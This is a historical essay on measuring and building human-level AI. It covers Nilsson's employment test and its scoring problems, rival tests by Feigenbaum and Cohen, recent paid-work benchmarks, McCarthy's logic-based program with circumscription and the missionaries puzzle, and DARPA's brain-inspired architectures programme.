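By 2005 researchers had many objections to the Turing test. Edward Feigenbaum, who had led much of Stanford's work on expert systems, liked it for offering a clear and tangible vision. But Feigenbaum (2003) pointed out in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* that human intelligence has many dimensions, which the judge has to combine into one verdict. The test also rewards a machine for hiding strengths that would be useful in a job such as bookkeeping. In a sample conversation that Turing wrote, the hidden player is asked to add two five-digit numbers, waits half a minute and gets the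 sum wrong.

Nilsson proposed his replacement, the employment test, in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", an article for the 25th anniversary issue of AI Magazine. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the central passage. Machines pass the test if they can do the work that people do for a living, and the share of jobs they can do acceptably measures the field's progress. They do not have to be mistaken for people. Employers already judge whether work is good enough, so the standard does not depend on AI researchers.

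Using jobs as the measure also let Nilsson answer Hayes and Ford, who had said that the world was not short of human cognition. He replied that however many people there are, researchers will keep trying to automate whatever people are still paid to do, because machines could cost less to employ.

Nilsson took his 22 examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 kinds of job. The table shows all 22. The grouping is not his, and some of the jobs could go in more than one column.

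| Mostly physical work | Work that needs somebody on the spot | Mostly desk work or conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Maid and housekeeping cleaner | Receptionist | Meeting and convention planner |
| Roofer's helper | Library assistant | Financial examiner |
| Farm, greenhouse or nursery worker | Lodging manager | Computer programmer |
| Dishwasher | Tour guide and escort | Procurement and sales engineer |
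| Home health aide | Retail salesperson | Paralegal |
| Small engine repairer | | Proofreader |
| Engine and other machine assembler | | Geographer |
| Security guard | | Marriage and family counselor |
| Hand packer and packager | | |

Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He replied that people do all of them, and asked, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, the successor to the Singularity Institute, ranks this test as harder than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as human students and gets a degree. A degree might qualify the robot for several jobs in the right-hand column, but it would help little with others, such as cleaning hotel rooms. Despite the test's difficulty, a group of AGI researchers who tried to draw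 up a roadmap for their field adopted Nilsson's goal as the best they could agree on.

If the test is taken literally, no person could pass it either. An unusually versatile person might master fifteen of the 1,500 jobs in a working life, a score of 1 per cent. People are general in the sense that most of them could have learned a great many of these jobs, even though each learns only a few.

### Jobs, workers and the score

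Suppose there are n jobs on the list. For each job i, let aᵢ be 1 if machines can do it acceptably and 0 if they cannot, and let wᵢ be the weight the job carries. The score is then

E = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Nilsson proposed measuring the fraction of jobs AI can do, which gives every job the same weight. An economist would probably prefer to weight each job by the number of people who do it. The two methods can give very different results, as in this invented town with 1,000 workers and five kinds of job.

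| Job (invented figures) | Workers | Can machines do it acceptably? |
|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 450 | No |
| Housekeeping cleaner | 300 | No |
| Home health aide | 200 | No |
| Proofreader | 30 | Yes |
| Geographer | 20 | Yes |

Machines can do two of the five jobs, so they score 40 per cent with equal weights. But only 50 of the 1,000 workers hold those two jobs, so the score weighted by the number of workers is 5 per cent. If machines then learn to sell everything in the shops, including shoes, the equal-weight score rises to 60 per cent and the weighted score to 50 per cent.

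The weighted score is the better guide to how automation might affect the town, but it is a poor guide to intelligence, because it can change when a shop hires more staff even if the machines are no more intelligent. Equal weights come closer to what Nilsson wanted because they reward variety, but the score then depends on how the jobs are divided. If the town's clerk splits "proofreader" into legal, medical and literary proofreader, machines can do four of the seven jobs, so the equal-weight score rises to 57 per cent while the weighted score stays at 5 per cent.

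The list of jobs also has to stay fixed. If the town dismisses its proofreaders and geographers and removes both jobs from the list because people no longer do them, the machines' score falls from 40 per cent to zero. A test of progress since 2005 should therefore use the jobs people did in 2005.

Counting how many people machines have put out of work would be a misleading substitute for the test. The reason is comparative advantage, a standard result in economics that Foresight Institute's article cites. Suppose that in an hour a machine can proofread 20 chapters or clean four rooms, while a person can manage one chapter or one room. The machine gives up proofreading five chapters for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. As long as there are too few machines to do everything, more work gets done if people clean the rooms. Machines would therefore pass the employment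 test for both jobs while people went on cleaning.

Jobs can also disappear without any machine having learned to do them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, objects that comparing AI with human abilities may be a poor guide to whether it will replace workers, because a new technology often transforms the whole process they worked in. Dishwashing is one of the jobs on Nilsson's list. Machines have washed dishes for over a century, and restaurants still employ people to scrape the dishes, load them and put them away. A restaurant that switched to paper plates would need neither the machines nor these workers, but the switch would not be progress in AI.

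### A collection of machines that passes

The most serious difficulty is that the score does not depend on how many machines it takes to do the jobs. Suppose engineers build 1,500 machines, each able to do only one job on the list. These would be performance programs of the kind Nilsson had complained about in 1995, yet together they would score 100 per cent. When a new kind of job appeared, none of them could do it, and the engineers would have to start again.

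A defender of the test could reply that nobody could ever build and maintain such a collection, but the number of staff required shows only that it would be expensive. DEC needed 59 technical staff to look after its expert systems. If each of the 1,500 jobs took as many, the collection would need 88,500, a large but not impossible number for a country with well over 100 million workers. The real number would be much higher, since DEC's systems did only small parts of anybody's job, and jobs change. The reply would be weaker if specialised machines became cheap to build.

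A more promising argument is that some of the jobs already require general intelligence. A marriage counsellor must know a fair amount about whatever a couple brings up, whether it is money, illness or relatives. However, people used to say something similar about chess, and Kuipers had warned at St. Thomas that researchers tend to find tricks that do a useful job well enough. For example, a recorded audio guide does much of a tour guide's work for visitors who have no questions. Answering a child, waiting for a man with a bad knee and leading the group round a closed gallery require far more intelligence. So the argument works only if the examiner applies "acceptably" strictly, to the job as people actually do it.

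Nilsson argued against pursuing automation with special-purpose systems. He wanted a habile system because he favored general-purpose, educable systems that people could teach to do any of the thousands of human jobs. But this was advice about how to pass the test, and a team that used special-purpose systems instead could get the same score.

In 1996 Nilsson had issued a challenge that suggests a remedy. He asked for a robot that could run errands and do odd jobs in an office building with no special equipment for robots. People in the building would know only what the robot could sense and how it could move, and could ask for anything they might reasonably expect of such a machine. It had to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson did not think its builders could foresee every request, so the robot would have to plan and learn. Nilsson names STAIR, a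 Stanford robot project, as working directly on this challenge.

Examiners could add the same condition to the employment test by keeping some jobs off the published list. Suppose a collection of 900 machines and a single habile system can each do 900 of the 1,500 published jobs, so both score 60 per cent. The examiners then announce ten new jobs and allow only the preparation a new employee would get, such as a manual, a supervisor and a few weeks' practice. The collection does none of them, while the habile system learns six. A switchboard that sent each request to the right machine would not help the collection, because none of its machines can do the new jobs. With this condition, the test would measure what Nilsson wanted to build, whereas machines other than habile systems might also do well on the version he published.

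### Educating a habile system

Nilsson advised starting with a system that had minimal, though still extensive, built-in abilities and could improve by learning. A paralegal's knowledge would not need to be built in, since human paralegals have to learn it too. But a machine with nothing built in would be unable to learn, like Minsky's cat in the algebra class.

Nilsson's proposal had precedents. Turing had suggested in 1950 that it might be easier to write a program like a child's mind and educate it than to write one like an adult's. Minsky argued in 1961 that a learning system cannot handle very hard problems unless it is first given a graded series of easier ones, each solvable with simple combinations of what it has already learned. A hotel could supply such a series. The machine might learn to recognise and fold a towel, then make up a room, then plan the cleaning of a whole floor around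 late departures, and eventually manage the hotel. The only alternatives Minsky saw were to give the system advanced resources at the start or to run a vast search like that of evolution. Nilsson thought the field had tried both and had produced useful tools, but not human-level AI.

For the early lessons, Nilsson pointed to four goals that Brooks had set. A machine should recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language as well as a four-year-old, have the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and understand other people as well as an eight-year-old. Nilsson called these important and perhaps necessary steps. He had no learning method that would reach them and did not claim to have one. In his 2008 lecture, he listed six broad approaches, grouping Turing's child program, Cassimatis's substrate and Lenat's plans for Cyc under education, and said that everyone would have to wait and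 see which would succeed.

Nilsson's answer therefore holds up well as a description of the goal but less well as a route to it. A single language model can now proofread a chapter, write a program and summarise a contract, and a user can teach it a new procedure in plain English. This makes it much closer to a habile system than to a collection of performance programs. But it spent most of its training learning to predict text of all levels mixed together, from picture books to legal judgments, rather than progressing in graded steps from nursery level. Not all of Brooks's steps proved necessary either, since language models were doing useful legal and programming work before any robot had the manual dexterity of a six-year-old.

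### Two rival tests

Feigenbaum wanted to keep the Turing test's hidden players without making the judge assess every aspect of intelligence at once. In his version, the machine competes against a leading practitioner of one field, such as astrophysics, and the judge is another leading practitioner of that field. She sets problems and asks for explanations, as she might with any colleague. The machine succeeds if she cannot identify the human more often than chance. Other experts then repeat the game in a few other fields.

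The judge in Feigenbaum's test is well qualified to recognise a good answer, and the machine does not need to make convincing small talk about its life. But the test covers only a tiny part of what Nilsson's does. A machine could reason like a great astrophysicist without being able to work in a shop. The test also has a smaller version of the collection problem, because three separate expert programs could win in three fields and have no way to learn a fourth. Feigenbaum set a standard for excellence, and Hart's chart shows that AI had often come closer to the skills of experts than to those of children.

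In the article just before Nilsson's in the anniversary issue, Paul Cohen of the University of Southern California focused more on finding tests that would help researchers make progress than on defining human-level AI. He valued the Turing test as a reminder of how broad human intelligence is, but thought it useless for guiding research, because nobody could pass it and researchers learned nothing from failing it. He once told a program in a Turing-test contest that his daughter's name was Allegra, and then asked it what her name was. The program's reply was a question about whether she was a big part of his problem. The failure was obvious, but it would have given the program's author little idea what to fix first.

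Cohen wanted tests that were only slightly out of reach and that grew harder as programs improved, as the rules of robot soccer did each year. A program's score should show where it went wrong. Entry should be inexpensive enough for students, and competitors should share their work so that newcomers could start from the previous year's best. One of his examples, a program that would write a five-page report on any subject, was named Handy Andy after the pseudonym of a student who wrote other students' term papers for money. Another was a "virtual third grader", tested on a dozen school skills that included long division and making a convincing argument. His example of a convincing argument was a letter in which Allegra asked Disney to stop killing the dragons in its films. A grader could give credit for stating a position and supporting it, and perhaps extra credit for tact.

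Nilsson's test meets some of these criteria. It gives partial credit, which the Turing test does not, and it covers an enormous range of abilities. But in 2005 almost any program would have scored close to zero, so developers could not have used the score to judge whether their programs were improving. Testing a machine in a single job might take months, and an employer's decision to dismiss it would not show what was wrong with its design. Cohen called the Turing test a goal rather than a test, and the same is true of Nilsson's.

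Nilsson and Cohen also disagreed, at least by implication, about whether poor work should count. Cohen thought researchers should insist on breadth and accept poor performance at first. He thought a program that summarised any children's book badly was a better start than one that analysed *Romeo and Juliet* well. In the invented town, a machine that did all five jobs badly would score zero on Nilsson's employment test, because none of its work would be acceptable, but Cohen would have been delighted with it. Later events supported Cohen on this point, since early language models wrote poorly about nearly everything before later ones improved on most subjects. Chatbots can now produce a report of the kind Cohen's Handy Andy challenge required in minutes. The challenge was a good intermediate step, but it would have been a bad definition of human-level AI, because a machine can write a report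 about roofing without being able to help a roofer.

### Present measures of paid work

In the measures closest to Nilsson's today, AI systems do pieces of paid work and people judge the results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents one such measure, developed at OpenAI, that covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A nurse's task might be to examine pictures of a skin complaint and write a consultation report. Other people from the same occupation then compare the AI's product with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

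In the autumn of 2025, the judges rated the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more time to reason, more background on the task and more supporting software. Whether a machine can do a job acceptably therefore depends on how much help it is allowed, as it does for a new employee.

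In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported a very different result that same autumn. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as animating a product, designing a building's interior or programming a small game. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 per cent. The successful projects were cheaper than average, so the best agents completed work worth only a little over 1 per cent of the set's total value of roughly $144,000. The score therefore depends on whether projects are weighted by price, just as a score based on jobs depends on whether they are weighted by number of workers.

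The best reported score was much higher thirteen months later. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting, and about 21 per cent for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both used real professional work, but the best scores on them in 2025 differed by a factor of nearly twenty. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for GDPval's tasks, and many involved video, sound or three-dimensional models, which AI systems of the time handled badly. Scores on Nilsson's employment test could vary as widely, depending on which parts of a job the examiners tested.

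Neither measure covers physical work, so even a perfect score on both would not show that a machine could do the jobs of the cleaner, the dishwasher or the roofer's helper on Nilsson's list. For GDPval, OpenAI chose occupations that people do mostly on computers. It includes nurses but tests their paperwork, not their physical care of patients. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client during the project. Of Nilsson's 22 jobs, only the eight in the right-hand column could consist largely of the kind of tasks these measures cover, and the marriage counsellor is doubtful.

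The AI system also receives a finished brief in both cases, whereas employees often have to work out what needs doing, as RADAR's users did with their inbox. Employees are also expected to be better at the job after six months than in the first week. Nilsson's argument for educable systems depended on that kind of improvement, which a set of separate tasks cannot measure.

Finally, the share of tasks an AI system can do does not determine the share of jobs it can do. For example, ten freelancers might have ten projects each, and a system might be able to do 41 of the 100. If those 41 are spread evenly, the system can do about four of each person's projects but nobody's whole job, so it scores zero on the employment test. If they include every project of four freelancers, it scores 40 per cent.

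## McCarthy's appeals for human-level AI through logic, 1996–2008

Nilsson could say how to recognise human-level AI but not how to build it, whereas McCarthy thought he knew at least where to start. Since the 1950s he had recommended giving programs their knowledge as statements in mathematical logic, and between 1996 and 2008 he combined this advice with repeated appeals to return to the field's original goal. He was unusually frank about what logic could not yet do, so much of his writing from these years consists of problems he wanted somebody to solve.

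### Twelve years of appeals

McCarthy presented "From Here to Human-Level AI" at a conference on knowledge representation in 1996 and later published a journal version (McCarthy, 2007). In a revised version that he put online between the two, he argued that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many researchers to redefine AI in ways that left people to do some of the work a human-level program would have to do for itself. In a lecture from the same period, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he added that taking these definitions seriously impeded progress, especially by students.

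In 2005 McCarthy addressed his appeal to all AAAI members in "The Future of AI—A Manifesto", a single page in the anniversary issue that also carried Nilsson's employment test. In a talk the year before, McCarthy (2004) had said he doubted that much of the work aimed at short-term payoffs was on any path to human-level AI, and remarked that the researchers did not claim it was. He wanted them to choose problems the way geneticists had chosen the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which has no practical use but breeds quickly and can be kept a thousand to a bottle. Chess had once seemed to be a good problem of this kind for AI. McCarthy's own favourite was a children's puzzle about crossing a river.

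In 2006, fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy gave a talk on why human-level AI had proved harder than it seemed in 1955. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, written that October, he admitted that nobody, including himself, had a well-accepted, plausible plan for reaching it. The greatest successes had come from programs for particular tasks, and a chess program did not know that it was a chess program. He thought a breakthrough still required new ideas.

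McCarthy's last appeal of the period, "The Well-Designed Child", was about what a machine should know before it starts to learn. He had circulated a version by 1997, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2008.

### What a program cannot know in advance

McCarthy thought that almost all experimental work in AI took place in what he called a bounded informatic situation, in which someone decides beforehand what to take into account. An astronomer predicting a comet's path, for example, may include gravity and ignore the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, somebody has to write a new theory. People usually face what McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation, in which they know only some of the facts and the relevant facts aren't fixed in advance. He considered a machine human-level if it could succeed in the common sense informatic situation.

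McCarthy's example was an exam question asking how to find a building's height with a barometer. The examiner expects students to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. To grade these replies, the examiner has to know about falling bodies, shadows and janitors, and no list made beforehand would cover everything the examiner might need to know.

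McCarthy held that a program in such situations would need, among other things, a way to use approximate concepts. Hillary and Tenzing certainly climbed Mount Everest in 1953, even though nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to it. Feeding a chicken is good for it and wringing its neck is bad, but no research on chickens will settle whether living comfortably until slaughter is better for it than living free among foxes. McCarthy thought it a waste of time to look for precise definitions of such concepts, and he wanted a logic that could draw firm conclusions without them.

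A program must also keep track of contexts. If a child believes that a blue block is red, "the block is red" is true in the context of her beliefs but false outside it. McCarthy proposed treating contexts as objects that a program can name, enter and leave. The program would also need some knowledge of its own state, such as whether it is using its thinking time well. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) tried to work out which forms of self-awareness would be useful to a machine. He made less progress on this than on the other problems. In his 2006 account, he wrote that he wanted programs to reason about their own methods of reasoning, but that after all these years he still had no specific proposals for how.

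### Circumscription

In ordinary logic, adding a fact never invalidates an earlier conclusion, because the proof from the old facts still holds. People, however, constantly withdraw conclusions when they learn more. A traveller who finds a rowboat assumes she can cross the river in it, but changes her mind when she sees a hole in it. She could not have avoided this by listing every condition for using a rowboat, because someone can always think of another. Reasoning in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions is called nonmonotonic.

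McCarthy's *Circumscription*, from 1980, gives a formal rule for it. The rule lets a program assume that the only things with a certain property P are those that the known facts force to have it. Let A(P) be the facts, and let A(Φ) be the same facts with another property, Φ, in place of P. Then for any Φ the program may assume that

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, if Φ also fits the facts, and everything with Φ has P, then nothing else has P.

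Suppose the facts are that a, b and c are blocks. Let Φ(x) mean that x is a, b or c. This fits the facts, since a, b and c are each one of the three, and everything with Φ is a block. So the program can conclude

∀x (Block(x) → x = a ∨ x = b ∨ x = c),

which means that there are no other blocks. Now somebody adds that d is a block. For Φ to fit the facts, d would have to be a, b or c, and nothing shows that it is. The program can therefore no longer reach its earlier conclusion. The traveller's boat works the same way if P is the property of preventing the boat's use. As long as the facts do not require anything to have that property, the program assumes that nothing does.

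Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that ordinary logic can derive every sentence that is true in all possible cases where the premises are true. McCarthy pointed out that any genuine extension of logic must therefore allow some conclusions that could be false even though the premises are true. For example, the conclusion about the three blocks is false if there is a fourth block.

### Missionaries, cannibals and oars

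In the river puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must all cross in a boat that holds two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank.

Saul Amarel, an early AI researcher, described each state of the puzzle by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, of which twelve break the rule about eating, and a student can easily write a program to search the rest. One solution takes eleven crossings:

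331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000.

A program can solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by searching for a sequence of crossings, which might start with two cannibals crossing and one bringing the boat back. McCarthy accepted the search but objected that the programmer had already done the interesting part by turning the English puzzle into three digits. In the 1980 paper he imagined explaining the puzzle to a man who proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told that there is no bridge, the man suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When shown the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording doesn't rule out any of this, but circumscription lets a program assume that there is no bridge or monster, because neither the puzzle nor common knowledge requires one to exist.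 If somebody then mentions a bridge, the program can no longer assume that there is none.

McCarthy conceded that this is safe only in puzzles, where by convention the writer mentions everything that matters. If six people really faced this problem at a river, a sensible adviser would look for a bridge even if no one had mentioned one.

McCarthy used the same puzzle to study elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in a new fact without starting again. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) listed twenty variations. In one of them there is an oar on each bank, and one person can row across with a single oar, but the boat needs both oars to carry two. Anybody can see that a cannibal should row over alone and bring back the second oar, after which the old solution works. In Amarel's description, however, this trip starts and ends at 331, so a search program that avoids repeating states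 would reject it, because the three digits don't record where the oars are. The programmer can add a fourth digit for the number of oars on the starting bank, so that the trip runs from 3311 through 3200 to 3312, but then it is again the programmer, not the program, who has understood the problem.

In another variation, three missionaries alone with one cannibal can convert him. They can do this after the first crossing in the standard solution, at state 310. Converting him leaves four missionaries on the starting bank. The program calculates the number on the far bank by subtracting this from three, so it gets minus one.

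Both changes are easy to make in English by adding a sentence. McCarthy wanted a logical language that could be extended in the same way. In one of his formal versions, he could let Jesus Christ join the missionaries and walk across by rewriting the rule about the boat's capacity, but he called this "education by brain surgery" because whoever did it had to know exactly how the rule was written. He could also add a separate sentence stating that any group able to cross can still do so if Jesus joins it. He thought this was probably cheating too, because the sentence doesn't mention walking on water. He admitted that he did not know how to write a version that would accommodate even most of the twenty variations.

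### The case against writing knowledge by hand

Minsky had long thought that logic did not suit common sense, and in his 1982 presidential address to AAAI he gave the example that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any number of others. McCarthy drafted a reply, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), whose full title adds "unless it is prevented from flying". With that clause and circumscription, a program can assume that a bird flies until it learns of something that prevents it, and people can add the exceptions one at a time. This deals with Minsky's point about form but leaves open who will supply the exceptions and how many there are.

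Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott at Yale gave a more damaging example in 1986. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The program is given the rules that guns stay loaded and people stay alive unless something abnormal happens, and that a shot from a loaded gun kills. In the obvious story, the only abnormal event is the man's death. In a second story, the only abnormal event is that the gun unloads itself during the wait, and the man survives. Circumscription minimizes abnormal events, so it rates the two stories equally. Researchers found ways to exclude the second story, but the repairs took years, and McCarthy granted that such problems had forced some formal theories into unintuitive forms. The method was still far from handling the barometer question.

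Critics concluded that hand-written logic was brittle and that machines should learn their knowledge instead. McCarthy had himself called expert systems brittle in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, but he blamed their lack of everyday knowledge, not their use of rules. He also distinguished logic from any particular logical language. A failure like the gun example does not show that logic is inadequate, because a different choice of concepts and symbols may succeed. This argument is correct, but it also means that no number of such failures could show that logic is inadequate.

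McCarthy's better argument was that any method would face the problems he had listed. He agreed that people do not seem to think in logic, but said that researchers had been looking for an alternative since the 1950s and had found nothing ready for common sense. In his 2004 talk, he said that logic was awkward but the other approaches were more so. He also allowed that a learning program might succeed without anybody understanding intelligence, but he answered "No" to the question "Bigger neural nets?"

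McCarthy thought that imitating the brain and analysing the problems the world presents should both succeed eventually, and in 2006 he called it silly to put all the field's resources into either. Few people took up his version of the second approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003, revised 2024), work on knowledge representation has mostly absorbed his project of formalising common sense.

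### A child with something built in

Turing and Minsky had both considered machines that learn as children do. McCarthy (2007), in slides for *The Well-Designed Child*, did not object to learning, but he thought a machine should not start as the blank slate that the philosopher John Locke thought a newborn was. The world consists largely of lasting solid objects, but the senses receive only changing surfaces. McCarthy bet that a blank slate would need a long time to infer that three-dimensional objects exist, and he did not think anybody had built a system that could. He argued that babies have good prejudices because of a billion years of evolution, and that engineers should build some into their robots. McCarthy (1997), in the preprint's abstract, compared this innate equipment with the universal grammar proposed by linguists, but said that it includes more than grammar.

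McCarthy's robot child would perceive motion as continuous and expect objects to keep existing when out of sight. It would distinguish how a thing looks from how it is, and recognise the parts of objects. It would assume that things come in natural kinds, such as lemons, and that there is always more to learn about each kind. It could also work backwards from a goal and observe its own thinking, which children begin to do by the age of three. He said these were just some ideas, not even a sketch of a design. A companion article, Sloman's *The well-designed young mathematician* (2008), placed the child among a wider range of possible requirements and designs, and related these to how people become able to do mathematics.

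McCarthy's main evidence was an experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke had repeated in 1993 with two-month-old babies. One group watched an object go behind a screen and a second object come out the other side, timed as if the first had hit it. After the babies had watched this until they were bored, the experimenters removed the screen. Sometimes the first object struck the second, and sometimes it stopped short and the second moved off anyway. The babies looked longer when the objects did not touch, as babies do when something surprises them. A control group that had not seen the first part looked equally long at both outcomes, so the gap between the objects did not by itself explain the longer looking.

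The experiment shows that the babies had inferred a collision they could not see. McCarthy concluded that their expectations about moving objects were innate, but this does not quite follow, since a two-month-old baby has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things. He proposed building a robot that could make the same inference "honestly", meaning that it could start with knowledge of collisions and of hidden objects but would have to combine the two itself.

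In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta came close to testing McCarthy's bet about blank slates. They trained a neural network, V-JEPA, to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos, then tested it on pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing while behind a screen. Nobody had programmed knowledge of objects into the network, but it made larger prediction errors on the impossible clips, much as the babies in Spelke's experiments looked longer at impossible events. A version trained on a single week of video still did better than chance.

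A week is not a lengthy process, so McCarthy seems to have lost the bet, at least for the permanence of objects. But the network was not quite a blank slate. It made its predictions in a compressed description of the scene that it had learned, and networks that predicted raw pixels did little better than chance. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, had made a similar point about AlphaZero, which its makers said had mastered Go from nothing. The program learned without examples of human play, but its designers had built in a method for searching through possible moves. The set of things people need to build in has turned out to be smaller and much more general than McCarthy's list.

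### Language models and altered puzzles

McCarthy thought that researchers using other methods would also face the problem of elaboration tolerance, and that "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet". Users of language models had noticed it by 2024. One question in *Misguided Attention*, a public collection of trick puzzles, uses the familiar farmer who has a wolf, a goat and a cabbage and can take only one at a time in his boat. But it asks only how he can get the goat across, so the answer is to row across with the goat. Models often gave the seven crossings that solve the usual puzzle.

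Kai Yan and colleagues tested this kind of mistake on a larger scale in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025). They changed a phrase in each of a set of elementary-school problems so that the well-known answer no longer applied. The scores of leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, fell by as much as 60 per cent.

Flaws in the questions may account for some of this loss. A reader who finds a famous puzzle with one condition missing may reasonably suppose that the writer forgot it. McCarthy's theory of puzzles depends on assumptions about what a writer would have mentioned, and when a model corrects an apparent misprint, its answer depends on the same kind of assumption. The farmer's goat is a fairer test because the question is complete and makes sense as written.

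A louder dispute followed *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models a river-crossing puzzle much like the missionaries puzzle, with pairs of actors and agents, and added pairs to make it harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved a disc-stacking puzzle that takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers took results like this as a sign that such models do not reason in a general way.

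Alex Lawsen replied within days that some of the river puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked the models down for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution. McCarthy had also gotten this limit wrong. He had written that four missionaries and four cannibals could cross with a boat for three, but five of each could not. Joohyung Lee then showed him that five could.

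Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain then repeated the test using only solvable puzzles, and found that models could solve some with more than a hundred pairs. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. A puzzle of that size has a solution only if the boat holds at least four, and then two pairs can row over and one pair row back until everybody is across. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings, but they all follow this pattern. Lawsen's objection does not explain why Claude failed with three pairs.

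Adding pairs also changes only a number, whereas McCarthy's oars add a new kind of object to the problem. A better test of elaboration tolerance would give a model his twenty variations one after another, and then in combinations he did not think of. Present models have a good way of handling such changes. Given the two oars, a model can write a short search program that includes their positions, run it, and write a different program when told of a leak. McCarthy asked for this when he said a system must construct its own bounded problem from an unbounded situation.

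McCarthy was right, then, that elaboration tolerance would be a problem for other methods as well as logic. He had also said that English is very elaboration tolerant when the reader has enough background knowledge, and language models support this claim. But researchers gave the models that knowledge by training ever larger neural networks, an approach he had ruled out.

### Learned models and proof checkers

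Logic has had more success in mathematics, but general programs for proving theorems were very slow, and the faster ones worked only in the areas they were built for. McCarthy thought that the largest qualitative gap between people and computers lay in heuristics, the rules of thumb that suggest what to try next. He had hoped since 1959 to give a program such advice in the form of logical statements, but almost forty years later he wrote that neither he nor anybody else had been able to make a start.

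Neural networks now supply the advice, which they learn from practice. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combines a neural network with Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed logical rules. The network suggests steps, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the network learns from the proofs that succeed. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. People first had to translate the problems into Lean's language. McCarthy had complained that programmers did this same part of the work for the missionaries puzzle.

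A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six new problems in ordinary English, without a proof checker. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, also solved five, with proofs in Lean. So a machine could find proofs of that difficulty without formal logic. Logic still helped with checking them, because a computer could check Aristotle's proofs, while mathematicians had to grade the English ones line by line. This distinction between finding and checking proofs fits McCarthy's remark that logic concerns how people ought to think rather than how they do.

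Lean gives less support to McCarthy's hope of putting common sense into logic. It doesn't need circumscription, because a mathematical proof is a bounded situation in which no unstated fact can turn up halfway through. Deciding what the problem is, however, is unbounded. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle produced a Lean proof that settled an old question about factorials posed by Paul Erdős. Erdős had worded the question so loosely that a trivial answer would have satisfied it, and mathematicians had to work out what he meant before anyone could say that the machines had answered it.

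## DARPA's brain-inspired architectures and their test suite, 2005–2008

While McCarthy was recommending logic, DARPA was funding an attempt to imitate the brain, the Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures programme (BICA). The programme belonged to the office where Brachman had made cognitive systems the goal, and its manager, David Gunning, also managed the work on learning assistants. The researchers designed architectures for whole minds and a set of tests for them, but DARPA never paid anyone to build the designs.

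### Taking the design from the brain

Allbright (2005), in *DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program*, quotes DARPA's reasons from its call for proposals. DARPA argued that traditional AI had achieved a good deal but had not produced an integrated, versatile system. It also argued that fifteen years of intensive research had taught neuroscientists enough about the brain's structure and function for engineers to base a cognitive architecture on it.

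In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, Richard Granger, who worked on one of the designs, compared the plan to the invention of flight. Flying machines use the same aerodynamic principles as flying animals, he said, and intelligent machines would come from the principles of natural intelligence. This is a fair argument for studying brains, but the history of flight shows how hard it is to know what to copy. Birds get both lift and thrust from flapping their wings. Inventors who copied the flapping mostly failed, and aeroplanes succeeded with fixed wings and a separate engine. In 2005 nobody knew which features of the brain were worth copying.

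The people involved also disagreed about the goal. Randall O'Reilly, who led the team at the University of Colorado, told Neurology Reviews that the long-term aim was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". Gunning told the same magazine that BICA was not meant to create general systems that think like people. He wanted programs for specific applications that could apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones.

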